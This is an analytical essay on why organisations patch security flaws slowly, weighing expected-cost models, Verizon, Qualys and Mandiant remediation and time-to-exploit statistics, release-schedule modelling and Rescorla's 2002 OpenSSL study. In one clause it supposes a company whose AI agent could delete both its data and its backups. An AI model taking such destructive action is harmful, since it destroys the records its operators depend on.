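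Installing a security patch makes financial sense when the cost of installing it, plus the chance that it is bad multiplied by the cost of recovering from it, is no more than the chance of a breach multiplied by the cost of a breach. Until then, waiting has the lower expected cost.

The expected cost of installing a patch falls with time, because other users install it and report any problems. The expected cost of leaving it uninstalled rises as attack tools spread. Suppose installation costs $500, recovering from a bad patch costs $20,000 and recovering from a breach costs $100,000. If one new patch in ten is bad, installing on the first day costs $2,500 on average, which is worth paying only if the chance of a breach without the patch is at least 2.5%. If a patch with no reported problems after a month has only a 2% chance of being bad, the average cost falls to $900, and a 0.9% chance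 of a breach is enough to justify installing it.

Beattie's team described slow patching as "actually not a failure, but a rational choice". To see how often patches go wrong, they looked up 136 catalogued flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 that had patches, makers later revised or withdrew 20, or about one in six. Half of the problems emerged within 17.5 days. Problems emerged more slowly after about 10 days and more slowly still after about 30, so the team suggested patching at one of those points.

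These figures are better evidence for caution than for any particular delay. The sample had only 20 bad patches, so the slowdowns at 10 and 30 days could be due to chance. The team had no general figures for how the chance of a breach grows with time, so it could not show that either date gives the lowest total cost. It noted that an old Linux system with known flaws might last only a few days on the internet before being breached. The patches are also more than twenty years old, and makers may have revised some of them because of problems that would never have affected most users.

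Administrators may also overestimate the risk of a bad patch. Adam Shostack, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that administrators remember bad patches and forget good ones. An administrator who misjudges the risk in this way will wait too long to patch, even with the right formula.

The benefit of delaying a patch also depends on other people installing it first. Beattie and colleagues point out in a footnote that delay would work much less well if everyone did it, because fewer users would install patches early and find the bad ones. Large organisations can avoid relying on strangers by trying a patch on a copy of their system.

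### Where waiting stops being sensible

In Gordon and Loeb's model, L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose the firm believes v is 0.05, and a breach would cost it $1 million and its customers another $4 million. Counting only its own loss, the firm should still spend nothing. Counting the whole $5 million, it should spend about $58,000. Gordon and Loeb later worked with colleagues to extend the model to losses borne by others. They found that including those losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected value, or about $74,000 in this example, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024).

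The result for reactive budgets has a similar gap, because it measures what attackers gain rather than what victims lose. A thief might sell a clinic's patient records for $10,000 and do the patients many times that much harm. Keeping thieves' profits low would not necessarily protect the patients.

The case for waiting also assumes that the organisation can survive the first loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because no sensible firm would treat a small chance of ruin as equal to its average cost. Barth and colleagues say that reactive methods are poorly suited to such attacks, since there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. In the example with five ways in, waiting stops being cheaper once each attack costs more than $90,000, and a firm that closed after one attack would never benefit from the later savings. A shop may be able to learn from a few fraudulent card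 payments, but a hospital can't wait until it has lost all its records before protecting them, and neither can a company whose AI agent is able to delete both its data and its backups.

The argument also fails if attacks go unnoticed, because the defender has nothing to learn from. Suppose again that managers see a 10% chance that their system is weak, and that half of all attacks on a weak system succeed. After ten attacks with no breach noticed, they can lower that chance to about 0.01% if they would notice every breach, but only to about 6% if they would notice one in ten. Managers who wrongly think they notice every breach will therefore feel almost certain that they are safe, on very weak evidence.

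Even an organisation that detects every attack gains from waiting only if it can respond before the next one. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender blocks a route between attacks, and in Barth's, the defender moves its budget in the same interval. An organisation that needs three months to install an urgent patch may learn exactly where attackers are getting in and still be breached again.

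## The view that defenders lack capacity, not will

Many organisations take weeks or months to fix even the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, which attackers have already used. On the third view, the people who run these organisations' systems want to fix such flaws and work hard at it, but can't keep up.

### More urgent flaws than organisations can finish

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), and the 2026 edition covers the year to October 2025. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) adds that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median number of KEV flaws each had to patch rose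 from 11 to 16. Verizon's researchers blamed the workload, writing that organisations often have more flaws than time to patch them.

Simple arithmetic supports this view. An organisation with the median number of KEV flaws that fixed them at the overall rate would have fully fixed about four in each year (38% of 11 and 26% of 16). This estimate is rough because it combines an overall rate with a median, but it is what would be expected if organisations could fix only a set number of flaws a year and the rest piled up.

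Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analyses more than a billion records that the company shared with Verizon. Each record covers one KEV flaw on one machine. Qualys sells the kind of tools it recommends for finding and fixing flaws, so the paper's conclusions deserve less trust than its counts.

| Year to October | Records | Still open 7 days after KEV listing | Still open after 28 days | Still open after a year | Fixed before KEV listing |
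|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 18.0% | 22.5% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The backlog grew in 2025 even though organisations fixed far more than before. They closed 480.2 million records, 68% more than in 2024, but the total number of records rose by 78%. Of every 100 records in 2024, organisations closed 96 and left 4 open. In 2025 there were 178 records for every 100 the year before, and organisations closed 162 and left 16 open, so the number left open quadrupled. The number of records closed before CISA listed the flaw rose by 30%, from 48.9 million to 63.7 million, but their share of the total fell.

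These figures exaggerate the growth in work. One automatic update can close a thousand records with almost no effort, and a company that starts scanning more of its machines creates more records without having more flaws. The rise from 11 to 16 that Verizon reported is probably a better guide to how many separate problems a typical organisation had to deal with.

Qualys argues that teams did not slow down in 2025, because the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days. But that median leaves out unfixed flaws. If a team fixed 90 of 100 flaws one year and 60 of 100 the next, abandoning the hardest ones, its median could stay the same or even improve.

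A better measure counts the unfixed flaws too. Seven days after detection, 60.2% of records were still open in 2025, against 58.3% in 2024, so teams nearly kept pace with a much larger load. The share still open seven days after the KEV listing rose by eight percentage points. The two measures differ only in their starting point, so most of the decline in first-week fixes came from organisations detecting flaws later relative to the listing, or fixing fewer of them beforehand, rather than from slower work after detection.

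### Why published medians disagree

Qualys reports a median fix time of 9 days, and Verizon reports 43. Both count from detection, but Qualys measures the time to repair one machine, while Verizon measures the time to a full fix, which presumably means that the organisation has repaired every affected machine. If a company patches nine laptops within 9 days and the tenth on day 43, the median laptop takes at most 9 days and the full fix takes 43.

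The same difference explains how organisations could close 91% of Qualys's records in 2025 but fully fix only 26% of KEV flaws. If each machine had a 91% chance of getting a patch, independently of the others, a flaw on 15 machines would have about a 25% chance of being patched on all of them.

Qualys found Follina, a 2022 flaw that attackers could trigger with a Word document, on about 400 machines in the average affected organisation. About 170 of those machines were still vulnerable on day 23, and 65 on day 91. After a year, the organisation had repaired 96% of them, but 15 were still vulnerable.

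The median also depends on when counting starts. Measured from the KEV listing instead of from detection, Qualys's median for 2025 is 13 days, up from 10 the year before. Both medians still cover only closed records. Verizon's 43 days probably has a similar limit, because a median across all flaws can't be calculated if organisations fully fixed only a quarter of them.

The kind of equipment matters even more. Qualys's medians for flaws in laptops and other user devices are consistently under 14 days. In the systems behind them, the median was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic application server and 232 for one in the software that runs Cisco network equipment. Separate studies of office laptops and network equipment could therefore report medians many months apart, even if they covered the same companies.

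### What slows a fix

This gap between laptops and infrastructure is some of the best evidence for the capacity view. If careless managers were the cause, organisations should be slow to fix both. Organisations also can't be waiting to learn whether attackers use these flaws, since every flaw in the comparison is on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. Some may have decided that a machine is safe because, for instance, a firewall blocks the attack. But much of the difference probably comes from the work and disruption of each fix.

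To fix a flaw, an organisation must first find the affected machines. Without a reliable inventory, it may not know that it owns an old test server, or that a product it bought contains the faulty code. Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework that developers build into Java applications, took a median of 49 days to close but an average of 266, because some machines took far longer than the rest.

Next, someone has to test the patch. A company can try a laptop update on a few volunteers' machines, but testing a change to a hospital's records system may require a second copy of the system and staff who know how it should behave. After the test succeeds, the team may still have to wait for a change window, a period when the organisation allows interruptions. A factory that runs day and night might have only a few a year.

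Legacy systems are even harder to secure, because the maker may no longer supply patches, or a machine may depend on an old version of Windows that its owner can't replace without buying new equipment. Often the administrator can then only isolate the machine and wait for someone to pay for a replacement.

Responsibility for patching is also divided. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) describes how one team typically tracks flaws, another controls the change windows, and a third installs the updates. The security team may know about a flaw but have no authority to restart the server. A team can also close its ticket before the patch has reached every machine.

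Some flaws seem to remain unfixed despite this process. In Qualys's 2025 data, the share of records still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, leaving about 47 million open. Qualys blames unclear ownership, old systems, restricted change windows and too little automation. That is plausible, but the records contain dates and not reasons, and neglect would produce the same pattern.

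### The cost of a release schedule

Verizon's researchers, quoted by the security company runZero (2026), suggest that patching may have a maximum speed, something like a "speed of light". At their best, organisations fix only 30% to 40% of KEV records in the first week after detection. Qualys found that this share barely changed over four years, while the number of records rose almost eightfold.

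The steady share of repairs is odd if the main shortage is labour, because a team that could make only a certain number of repairs a week would have fixed a much smaller share as the load grew. It looks more like the effect of fixed waiting times, such as those for approvals and change windows. Hiring more people to install patches would not shorten those waits.

Omelchenko examined what such waits do to an average. Suppose an organisation releases patches every T days, and each release reaches a fraction α of the machines still waiting. The average wait is then

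T/2 + T(1 − α)/α

The first part is the wait for the next release, and the second is the extra time for machines that miss it. Under these assumptions, all three schedules below have an average wait of 30 days.

| Time between releases | Share of waiting machines each release reaches | Unpatched on day 20 | Unpatched on day 60 | Capacity lost to the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 40% | 52% | 13% | 1.3% |
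| 30 days | 67% | 56% | 11% | 5.2% |
| 60 days | 100% | 67% | 0% | 17.4% |

Although the three schedules look equally good on average, the safest one depends on when an attack comes. The 15-day schedule is safest against an attack on day 20, because it leaves 52% of machines open instead of 67%, while the 60-day schedule is safest after day 60, because by then it leaves none open.

The last column comes from Omelchenko's model of attackers who switch methods as defences change, for example from exploiting flaws to using stolen passwords. In the model, defenders can withstand pressure from such attackers up to a limit, beyond which they fall further behind with each release. Installing patches in batches rather than continuously, at the same average speed, lowers that limit by 17.4% when releases come every 60 days.

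Omelchenko invented the example organisation, so these percentages do not describe any real one. They also depend on how quickly attackers and defenders adapt. The loss stayed above about 12% for 60-day releases and between 3% and 8% for monthly ones across a 16-fold range of attacker adaptation speeds. Splitting a monthly release into stages, so that some machines get it earlier, did not remove the loss.

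### The surge of 2026

Verizon's figures stop in October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws in very large numbers. Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday. *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives totals of 120 fixes in May, 570 in July and 974 in September. For October, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) gives 1,413, and *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) gives 1,415. Press counts can differ from Microsoft's own. For June, Infosecurity Magazine gives 200, but Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219.

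*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by October. The company's previous record for a whole year was 1,261, in 2020. Microsoft (2026) explained in May that advanced AI models were finding more problems in code its engineers had already studied closely.

Sean Atkinson, security chief at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues that AI has made flaws cheap to find without making them much cheaper to fix. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* cites a 2025 contest in which seven automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task. They also found 18 real flaws, of which 11 received patches. AI can draft patches too, but people still have to test and schedule them, and check that users have installed them.

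The strain also affects the organisations that help administrators decide what to fix. NIST's analysts add details, such as severity, to entries in the US national vulnerability database. Atkinson reports that they processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In April 2026 NIST began prioritising KEV flaws and flaws in software that the federal government uses or other critical software, with no date set for analysing the rest.

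The number of flaws is still a poor measure of an administrator's workload. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again*, reports that 1,102 of the October flaws were in Windows, but a single monthly update to a Windows computer installs many fixes. Only one of the October flaws was already under attack when Microsoft released the patches. FIRST, which runs the EPSS predictions, expects about 66,000 new flaws across all software in 2026. But Atkinson reports FIRST's finding that only about 7% of flaws are either in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score above 10%, and that the number needing prompt action has stayed nearly flat. Atkinson accepts this and concludes that organisations' real problem is their inability to tell quickly which flaws matter to them.

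That ability would help a company with many different products more than one whose computers all update themselves. Larger updates may also take longer to test, because they change more code. It is too early to say whether the surge has lengthened patch lag, and the surge cannot explain why patching got worse in 2025.

### Whether capacity is a choice

Critics can reply that capacity depends on budgets. Managers decide how many administrators to hire, whether to automate updates and whether to buy a second server so that staff can restart the first without interrupting anyone. If they refuse to fund these things, the organisation lacks capacity because its managers were unwilling to pay for it.

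*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) seems to support this reply. Abbasi, who leads Qualys's threat research, describes a minority of organisations that routinely patch flaws before CISA lists them, using the same public information as everyone else. If they can do this, others could apparently choose to as well.

The data are weaker than this suggests. Qualys' *Threat Research Report* (2026) reports that 15% of organisations had patched by the time CISA listed a flaw, but in the company's full study the 15% is a share of vulnerable machines. Those machines could belong to a few organisations that patch quickly or be spread across nearly all of them. CISA may also list a flaw months after its patch comes out, and by then a laptop with automatic updates will have installed the patch without anyone predicting an attack.

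The years before 2025 are better evidence that organisations can expand their capacity. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of KEV records more than quadrupled, yet the share still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 27%. Part of that improvement may reflect an unusual first year, when the new catalogue included many old flaws. But investment has worked on user devices, where organisations have automated updates and the median time to fix stays under 14 days even for flaws with more than 12 million records each.

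At a large company, patching may be slow today because the company was slow to invest years earlier. Its administrators may be unable to install an urgent patch this week because the directors once decided against a spare server or a proper inventory. Even if the directors change their minds now, either will take months to put in place. A small clinic may never have had that choice. If its only scanner runs on software its maker no longer supports, and the clinic can't afford a replacement, telling its managers to care more about security won't fix the flaw.

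## Whether exploitation now comes before the patch

An organisation can't install a patch that doesn't exist, however willing and well staffed it is. If attackers usually strike before the vendor has a fix, better patching habits or more administrators would not have kept those attackers out, and it would be wrong to blame the organisations for patching too late.

The best-known evidence comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. In a shorter article announcing the findings, also titled *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes this to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

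### What Mandiant averages

For each flaw, Mandiant counts the days from the release of the patch to the first known attack anywhere in the world. The mean covers the flaws that Mandiant tracked as exploited in the period and counts each flaw once, however many companies were attacked. It therefore does not show how long a typical organisation has before attackers reach it.

Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives the earlier values in the series, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the value for 2023.

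| Period | Mean time to exploit | Share of flaws that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

Most of the flaws Mandiant tracked in 2018–19 were already zero-days, meaning attackers exploited them before a patch was available. The mean time from patch to exploitation was still 63 days because attackers first used a minority of the flaws long after the patch. The mean's later fall below zero therefore does not mark when attackers began exploiting flaws before the patch.

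A very small number of flaws may account for most of the 63-day mean. The zero-day share for 2018–19 comes from *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), which studied 60 flaws that attackers had exploited, or that had received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019. One of them had a CVE number from 2010 but was first seen exploited in 2019. If the mean covers the same 60 flaws, that one flaw accounts for about 50 of the 63 days.

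Mandiant's samples for 2021–22 and 2023 include only flaws disclosed in those years, so they could not include a nine-year wait before the first attack. Part of the fall from 63 days may have occurred because Mandiant changed which flaws it counted. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws. A flaw disclosed in December 2025 but first exploited in 2027, for example, could not have raised an estimate that Mandiant published in March 2026.

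Some of the fall is probably real. In 2021–22, attackers took more than six months after disclosure to start exploiting 23 of the 93 flaws that were not zero-days. In 2023 they took that long with only 2 of 41, even though the last flaws of that year had about nine months to be exploited before Mandiant published its analysis.

The mean is also very sensitive to a few extreme cases. Seven of the 246 flaws in the 2021–22 sample were under attack but had no patch. Mandiant stopped counting days for those at the end of the year in question. Duo reports that without this limit the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32. Seven flaws could therefore move the mean by 12 days, the same amount it fell between 2023 and 2025.

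The number of zero-days has not grown. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts depend on how good investigators are at noticing zero-day attacks, and investigators have probably improved.

### How a few long attacks change the mean

In this invented example, attackers exploit five flaws.

| Flaw | First attack | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days after the patch | 2 days |
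| B | 6 days after the patch | 6 days |
| C | 15 days after the patch | 15 days |
| D | 18 days before the patch | −18 days |
| E | 40 days before the patch | −40 days |

The times add up to −35 days, so the mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. But the median is 2 days, and an organisation that installed every patch on the day it came out would have fixed three of the five flaws before attackers exploited them. Someone who knew only the mean might conclude that fast patching was useless.

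If attackers had used flaw E for 312 days before the patch, the mean would fall to about −61 days, but the median would still be 2. Some attacks do last that long. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of 312 days, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy.

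The zero-days in Mandiant's data usually had a much shorter period of known exploitation. Software makers patched 101 of the 153 zero-days from 2021 and 2022 within a week of the first known exploitation. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Bilge and Dumitraş measured the time to disclosure, not to the patch. But they searched for attacks that had gone unnoticed at the time, and their results suggest that the first known exploitation of a zero-day can be much later than the actual first exploitation.

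The share of flaws that were zero-days is a better guide than the mean to how often attackers come first. For 2023 that share was 70%, which supports Kutscher's "routinely" better than the mean of −7 does. But it covers only the 138 flaws Mandiant tracked, and a company that investigates serious break-ins may well see more zero-days than a typical administrator would.

### What public records show

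Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to establish from public records whether the patch or the attack came first. They found a dated patch for only 590 of 3,758 exploited flaws, or 15.7%. Many other records mention a fix but not its release date.

Of the 590 flaws, 135 were set aside because their exploitation date was a day on which a catalogue had added or imported a large batch of flaws. Another 89 had the same date for the patch and the exploitation, so either could have come first. Of the remaining 366, the patch came first for 307, by a median of 188 days, and exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. The patch therefore came first for about five in six of these 366 flaws, which seems to contradict Mandiant.

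The date a catalogue lists a flaw as exploited shows only that attacks had begun by then, and the first attack may have come long before. Suppose attackers begin using a flaw on 20 February, the maker releases a patch on 1 March, and a catalogue lists the flaw on 5 September. The flaw was a zero-day with a true time to exploit of −9 days, but calculating from the listing date gives 188 days.

Records can also make exploitation appear to come before the patch when it came after. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a software library release a fix for a flaw on 1 June, attackers exploit it on 3 June, and a catalogue lists it on 5 June. Red Hat, which supplies a version of Linux to businesses, releases its own package with the fix on 12 June. If the only dated patch is Red Hat's and the catalogue date is used for the attack, exploitation appears to have come a week before the fix, although it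 came two days after.

Some of the 59 cases are probably like this, because the patch date comes from Red Hat in 42 of them and the exploitation date comes from a catalogue in 50. But a company that gets the library only through Red Hat had nothing to install until 12 June, so the recorded order is the one that matters for that company.

The study therefore can neither confirm nor refute Mandiant's figures. Only 22 of the 590 flaws had an exploitation date from a honeypot or similar sensor. Mandiant's analysts look for the first attack itself, so their dates should be more accurate. But they publish mainly totals and averages, so outsiders can't check the dates for individual flaws.

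In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, in October 2026, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually dates on which someone had published exploit code, because one of their data sources had stored both kinds of event under the same label. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. They found the mistake because they had kept the source of every date.

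### How a patch can reveal the flaw

A patch can lead to attacks on a flaw that nobody had exploited before. Anyone can compare the program's code before and after the fix, and the changed lines show where the flaw was.

Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (*Pocevolve*, 2026) give the example of dirty-json, a small JavaScript package for reading badly formatted data. A fix titled "(probably) fixed REDOS issues" changed one pattern the package used to recognise quoted text. In a ReDoS attack, carefully chosen text keeps a program searching for a match for so long that it stops responding. A reader who knows the term can tell from the title what kind of attack works, and from the changed pattern roughly what text to send.

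Tran's team retrieved the fixes for 26,803 flaws from the code-sharing site GitHub. For 97.1% of the flaws, developers had saved the fix to the project's code before the flaw's CVE entry appeared. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147. During that gap, attackers who watch the project can study the fix, while most administrators have no public warning that they need it.

These figures cover only the roughly 7% of CVE entries for which the team could retrieve a fix from GitHub, so they describe open-source projects rather than products like Windows. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a commercial program, but this takes more skill because they usually don't have the source code. AI models can now write working exploits from some fixes.

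Users can't always install a fix that developers have already written. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mention one flaw whose fix was in the project's code but not yet in any released version. For another flaw, the fixed version came out 20 days before disclosure. Anyone who updated routinely would have been safe before hearing of the flaw, while an organisation that updates only in response to warnings would have remained vulnerable for those 20 days.

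Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its patch, as Metrick and colleagues found in two cases. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that, of the 41 flaws from 2023 that attackers first exploited after the patch, they exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

This weakens the case for letting other people try a patch first. The longer of the two delays that Beattie's team suggested, 30 days, would have been too long for more than half of these 41 flaws.

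### What faster patching can still prevent

Mandiant's figures for 2023 allow a rough estimate of how much an organisation gains by patching faster. The table assumes that the organisation uses all the affected products and that the times to first attack run from the patch's release.

| Organisation installs each patch | Flaws attacked before a patch existed | Flaws first attacked while the patch was waiting | Total, out of 138 |
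|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 97 | 5 | 102 |
| After 7 days | 97 | 12 | 109 |
| After 30 days | 97 | 23 | 120 |

Patching within a day instead of a month would take a great deal of work, and would put the organisation ahead of the first attack on only 18 more flaws. But that count leaves out most of the benefit, because the first attack on a flaw may hit only one or two victims, and more attacks usually follow.

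Attackers who alone know about a zero-day tend to use it sparingly, since every attack risks exposing it. Once the flaw is public, they have less reason to hold back, and other groups start exploiting it too. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure.

One of the flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 was in NetWeaver, a platform for running SAP's business software. According to Mandiant, at least four groups had probably exploited the flaw before SAP released a patch in April, and six more exploited it afterwards. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch and three more did so after it. Both flaws were zero-days, but prompt patching would still have kept out the later groups.

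In an invented example, attackers start using a flaw a week before its patch comes out. Each organisation with the flaw has a 0.1% chance per day of a break-in during that week. Once the patch is out and the flaw is public, the chance rises to 1% per day until the organisation installs the patch. An organisation that takes 43 days to install it has about a 36% chance of a break-in overall, and one that takes 3 days has about a 4% chance, although the time to exploit is −7 days for both. If the daily chance had stayed at 0.1%, the slower organisation's risk would have been about 5%, so the value of fast patching depends on how much attacks increase after disclosure.

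Slow patching therefore remains a problem even though the mean is negative. *M-Trends 2026*, which gives the −7 figure, also describes routers and other network equipment that organisations patch late or leave out of their patching programmes. Attackers can keep breaking into these devices through old flaws without having to find new ones.

Patching has no effect on many other break-ins. In 2025, attackers used exploits to get in in 32% of the intrusions where Mandiant could identify the method of entry. They also got in by deceiving staff over the phone, using stolen passwords, or using access that another group had already gained.

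Before a patch exists, an organisation has to rely mainly on protections already in place. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026, executive edition) recommends isolating servers that face the internet and giving users and programs only the access they need, as well as patching quickly. A company that loses its records to a zero-day attack had no patch to install, but it may have waited too long to pay for these protections.

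A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. In the SAP break-ins, attackers installed hidden ways to return that could keep working after the company had repaired the original flaw. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, but many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days. An organisation that installs the patch for a zero-day within hours may therefore be unable to tell whether someone had already got in.

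## Whether attacks are what make organisations act

If organisations secure their systems only after attacks, we would expect them to do little about a flaw when it is announced and a great deal once attackers start using it. A good way to test this is to track the same machines through both events. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) did this for web servers running OpenSSL, a free code library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors.

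### The OpenSSL servers of 2002

On 30 July 2002 a member of the OpenSSL team announced a flaw that let attackers take over web servers over the internet. The team released patches within minutes and a corrected version an hour later. Most suppliers of free operating systems had updates ready within about two days. All of these fixes were free, and administrators needed only time to install them.

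Rescorla had heard about the flaw beforehand and was ready to measure the response. He compiled a list of 891 suitable servers from Google searches for 10,000 random dictionary words. Twice a day, a program sent each server a message with a field one byte too long. Repaired servers rejected the message and unrepaired ones accepted it without harm, so the program measured whether each server was open to attack, not just which version it advertised.

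| Time since the announcement | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 84% |
| 1 week | 77–80% (the paper gives both figures) |
| 2 weeks | Just over two-thirds |
| 27 days | 60% |
| 45 days | Almost 60% |

On day 45, 13 September, an administrator reported Slapper, a worm that used the flaw to copy itself from one machine to the next. Administrators who had ignored the flaw for six weeks then began to fix it.

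Rescorla fitted a curve to each round of fixing. If V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable, and t is the number of days since the announcement or since the worm, the curves are

V = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60 after the announcement

V = 28e^(−0.08t) + 33.1 after the worm

The last number in each is the level at which fixing would eventually stop. (The paper prints 0.008 in the second formula, almost certainly by mistake. That value would leave 55% of the servers vulnerable after 30 days, but the paper's graph runs down to about 35%.)

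The slope of each curve gives the speed of fixing. Just before the worm, the first curve was falling by 0.03 percentage points a day, or about one server every four days. Just after the worm, the second was falling by 2.2 points a day, or about 20 servers a day. Fixing became about 80 times faster. The exact multiple is unreliable, because the first curve was almost flat by then and Rescorla had fitted it only to the first four weeks. Even with the printed value of 0.008, fixing would have become about eight times faster.

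This is the clearest evidence that attacks make administrators act, but the announcement of the flaw had at least as much effect. It led to fixes on about 40% of the servers before any worm existed, including 16% on the first day. The worm led to fixes on about another 27%, if the second curve correctly predicts where fixing would stop. Rescorla concluded that administrators fall into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act when they learn of a flaw, those who act when exploits begin to circulate, and those who never act. The common complaint that administrators act only after attacks fits just the second group well.

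### Why some administrators waited

Some administrators may have missed the announcement in July, but Rescorla doubts that this explains most of the change, since news of the worm spread through the same channels. Rescorla also found that in the first round, independently run servers with the latest version of OpenSSL were more likely than others to get the fix. After the worm, having the latest OpenSSL no longer made a significant difference, but having the latest version of Apache, the web server program that used OpenSSL, did. The latest Apache closed a hole for which exploits were already circulating, so Rescorla infers that administrators who had installed it were people who responded to exploits.

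Beattie's team argued that waiting for an exploit before upgrading can be sensible, and the history of this flaw partly supports that view. The first corrected version of OpenSSL contained a new weakness that let an attacker crash the server. The second had compilation problems, and the OpenSSL team released a third on 9 August. Anyone who waited for the worm went straight to the third version, while most of those who had upgraded early seem never to have upgraded again.

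But an administrator who waits for an exploit has to patch quickly once it appears. On the second curve, half of the servers that administrators eventually fixed after the worm appeared were still vulnerable nearly nine days later. Slapper picked addresses at random and attacked any vulnerable Linux server it found, so these servers could have been infected on any of those days. Administrators who had chosen to wait for good reasons should have been quicker. Rescorla's program also could not distinguish patches installed to keep the worm out from patches installed to clean up after an infection.

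Sites that didn't upgrade also put others at risk, because Slapper linked the machines it captured into a network that could flood other websites with traffic. Rescorla mentions a proposal that sites likely to suffer such floods should pay other sites to upgrade. This would make sense only if those other sites had too little reason of their own to upgrade.

There was also an easier remedy than the patch. The flaw was in SSLv2, an outdated version of the encryption protocol that hardly any visitor still needed, and an administrator could switch it off by changing one setting and restarting the server. Even a very busy administrator could have found time for this, and it involved no new code that might be faulty. If either limited capacity or sensible caution were the whole explanation, many servers should have had SSLv2 switched off within days, but at most ten did at any time, and only five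 did consistently.

Most of these administrators probably didn't know that the option existed, so this is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. More than 90% of suppliers' warnings didn't mention that only systems using SSLv2 were at risk. Some suppliers also told people to reinstall programs that the flaw did not affect, which made the job look bigger than it was. Better instructions might have protected many servers even if nobody cared more about security.

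Evidence from hosting companies, which run websites for many customers, gives some support to the view that organisations lack capacity. Rescorla grouped the servers by how many their operator appeared to have in the sample.

| Servers with the same operator | Still vulnerable on day 27 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 71% |
| 5–15 | 50% |
| 15–30 | 33% |
| 30–100 | 15% |

Companies that manage many servers probably have staff to maintain them, and one decision can get dozens of machines repaired. However, the pattern is based on few companies. All 69 servers in the last row belonged to one firm, Verio, which repaired many of its machines at about the same time.

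Another hosting company, Alabanza, had fixed nothing by day 27 but fixed everything once the worm appeared. It evidently had the people and skills, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for its delay. It wasn't waiting for a better patch either, because the third version had been out for more than two weeks by day 27. Only the critics' view predicts firms that could easily act but wait for an attack, and Alabanza is about the closest example in the study. It may still have judged that the flaw was unlikely to attract attackers, but nobody asked the company why it waited.

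### How far one flaw can be trusted

OpenSSL's users should have been quicker to act than most. They had chosen to install security software, their servers were always exposed to the internet, and many were experienced administrators. A sample drawn from Google leaves out private sites and large sites that block searches, and these omissions might bias the results in opposite directions.

Other flaws from the same period suggest that the reluctant group was large but varied in size. Rescorla cites a study of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, in which the vulnerable share levelled off at about 20%. The researchers had warned some of the operators, which may have lowered the figure. The Apache hole suggests that exploits are not always enough to make operators upgrade. Months after it became public, with exploits circulating, the internet survey company Netcraft found that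 75% of the encrypted Apache servers it tracked were still running old versions, though some may have had a patch that left the version number unchanged.

The Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web servers in 2001. Moore, Shannon and Claffy reported in 2002 that administrators' response to it varied with the ending of a site's address, such as .com or .uk. Rescorla found no sign of this pattern among the OpenSSL servers, but with only 891 servers could easily have missed a modest difference.

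### Exploited flaws against the rest

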